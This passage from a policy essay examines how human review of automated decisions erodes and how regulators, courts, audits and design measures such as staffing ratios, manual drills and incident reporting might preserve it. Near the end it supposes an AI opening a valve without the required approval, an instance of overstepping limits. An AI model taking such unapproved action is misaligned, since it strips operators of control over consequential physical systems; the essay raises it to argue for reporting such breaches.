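The third guardrail would provide the outside checking that the US–China talks lack. But it applies to the companies that build AI, and the published outline names no decision that governments or armies must reserve for people. A ministry could automate every benefit refusal without breaching the guardrail. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may make the outline more specific. G20 declarations require consensus and are not legally binding. Britain will also have no AI statute to offer as a model for now, because the government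 wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Fines, court orders and audits

Regulators inside a country have much stronger powers. European data protection authorities can enter a company's premises, examine its equipment, demand records and prohibit a use of data. Fines for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

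The best-known fines have been much smaller, and mostly for failing to explain decisions. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for not giving a customer understandable reasons why its software had refused them a credit card. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for a similar failure. Italy's regulator came closer to enforcing human review in 2021, when it fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders whom the software had shut out of work had no proper way to get a person to intervene.

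Courts can pressure companies to disclose how they use automated decisions. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not given drivers the information about automated decisions that the appeal court had required. The appeal court had earlier found that Uber's reviews were largely symbolic, but that finding depended on Uber having the burden of proof. If the drivers had carried it, they would have needed records that only Uber held.

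Regulators find it easier to punish a missing safeguard than poor attention. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The software generated 711 warnings, but the window showed only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss it without reading the rest. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order, although other controls had stopped part of it. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. They did not have to establish what the trader was thinking to criticise the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

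New York City's law on hiring software shows the limits of letting employers decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit if they use software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Some of the others may not have used such software, but the researchers could not tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency relied on complaints, and had received two in two years.

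The EU's AI Act will give inspectors more evidence from December 2027. High-risk systems must record events automatically, organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can demand documents and sometimes source code. But the Act does not explicitly require a log of how long a reviewer spent on each case. Six months of logs is also too short to show human review eroding, which may take years. An inspector would need to compare this year's review times with those from the year the system started.

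### Designs that might slow erosion

Reformers have proposed several features to keep a ban from weakening over time. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a rule about AI decisions, so the evidence comes from other fields.

A short list of reserved decisions lets inspectors check each kind more thoroughly. If an agency has 200 inspection days a year and a proper check takes five, it can make 40 checks. That allows two checks for each of 20 kinds of decision, or ten for each of four. The evidence for short lists is mostly historical. The ban on machine launch decisions and the French rule for judges have lasted, whereas California's attempt to cover every high-risk output from a utility's software collapsed within months.

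Expiry dates on exceptions to a ban work badly if the official who wants the exception can renew it. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years. An exception should therefore lapse unless a different body votes to continue it.

Governments can publish logs of waivers even for secret work. Since 1968 American law has required yearly reports on court-approved wiretaps, and these give the number of applications and refusals without naming the targets. The Pentagon could likewise publish the number and length of its autonomous-weapon waivers. However, judges still approve nearly every wiretap application, so publication may inform people without changing what officials do.

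The evidence for minimum staffing is better. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a minimum ratio of nurses to patients on certain wards in 27 hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared them with 28 other hospitals and found that the death rate fell significantly only where the minimum applied. Claims offices differ from hospitals, but the ratio is worth copying because managers can't meet it by keeping the same staff and doubling the work.

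Regular drills without the AI would preserve people's ability to take authority back. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and people knew how to use them. Drills should include judgment as well as physical tasks. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures.

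Incident reports could reveal that people are starting to break a ban before this causes harm, if staff feel safe making them. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others since 1976, and now has more than two million. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The reporting system shows that people will report their own mistakes under the right terms, but it is harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented.

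Whether a breach gets reported also depends on how the rules define an incident. A British bill described by the Prime Minister's Office would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. If an AI opened a valve without the required approval but caused no damage, that would probably not count as an attack. Checking a ban on delegation requires reports of such events, because harmless breaches come before harmful ones.
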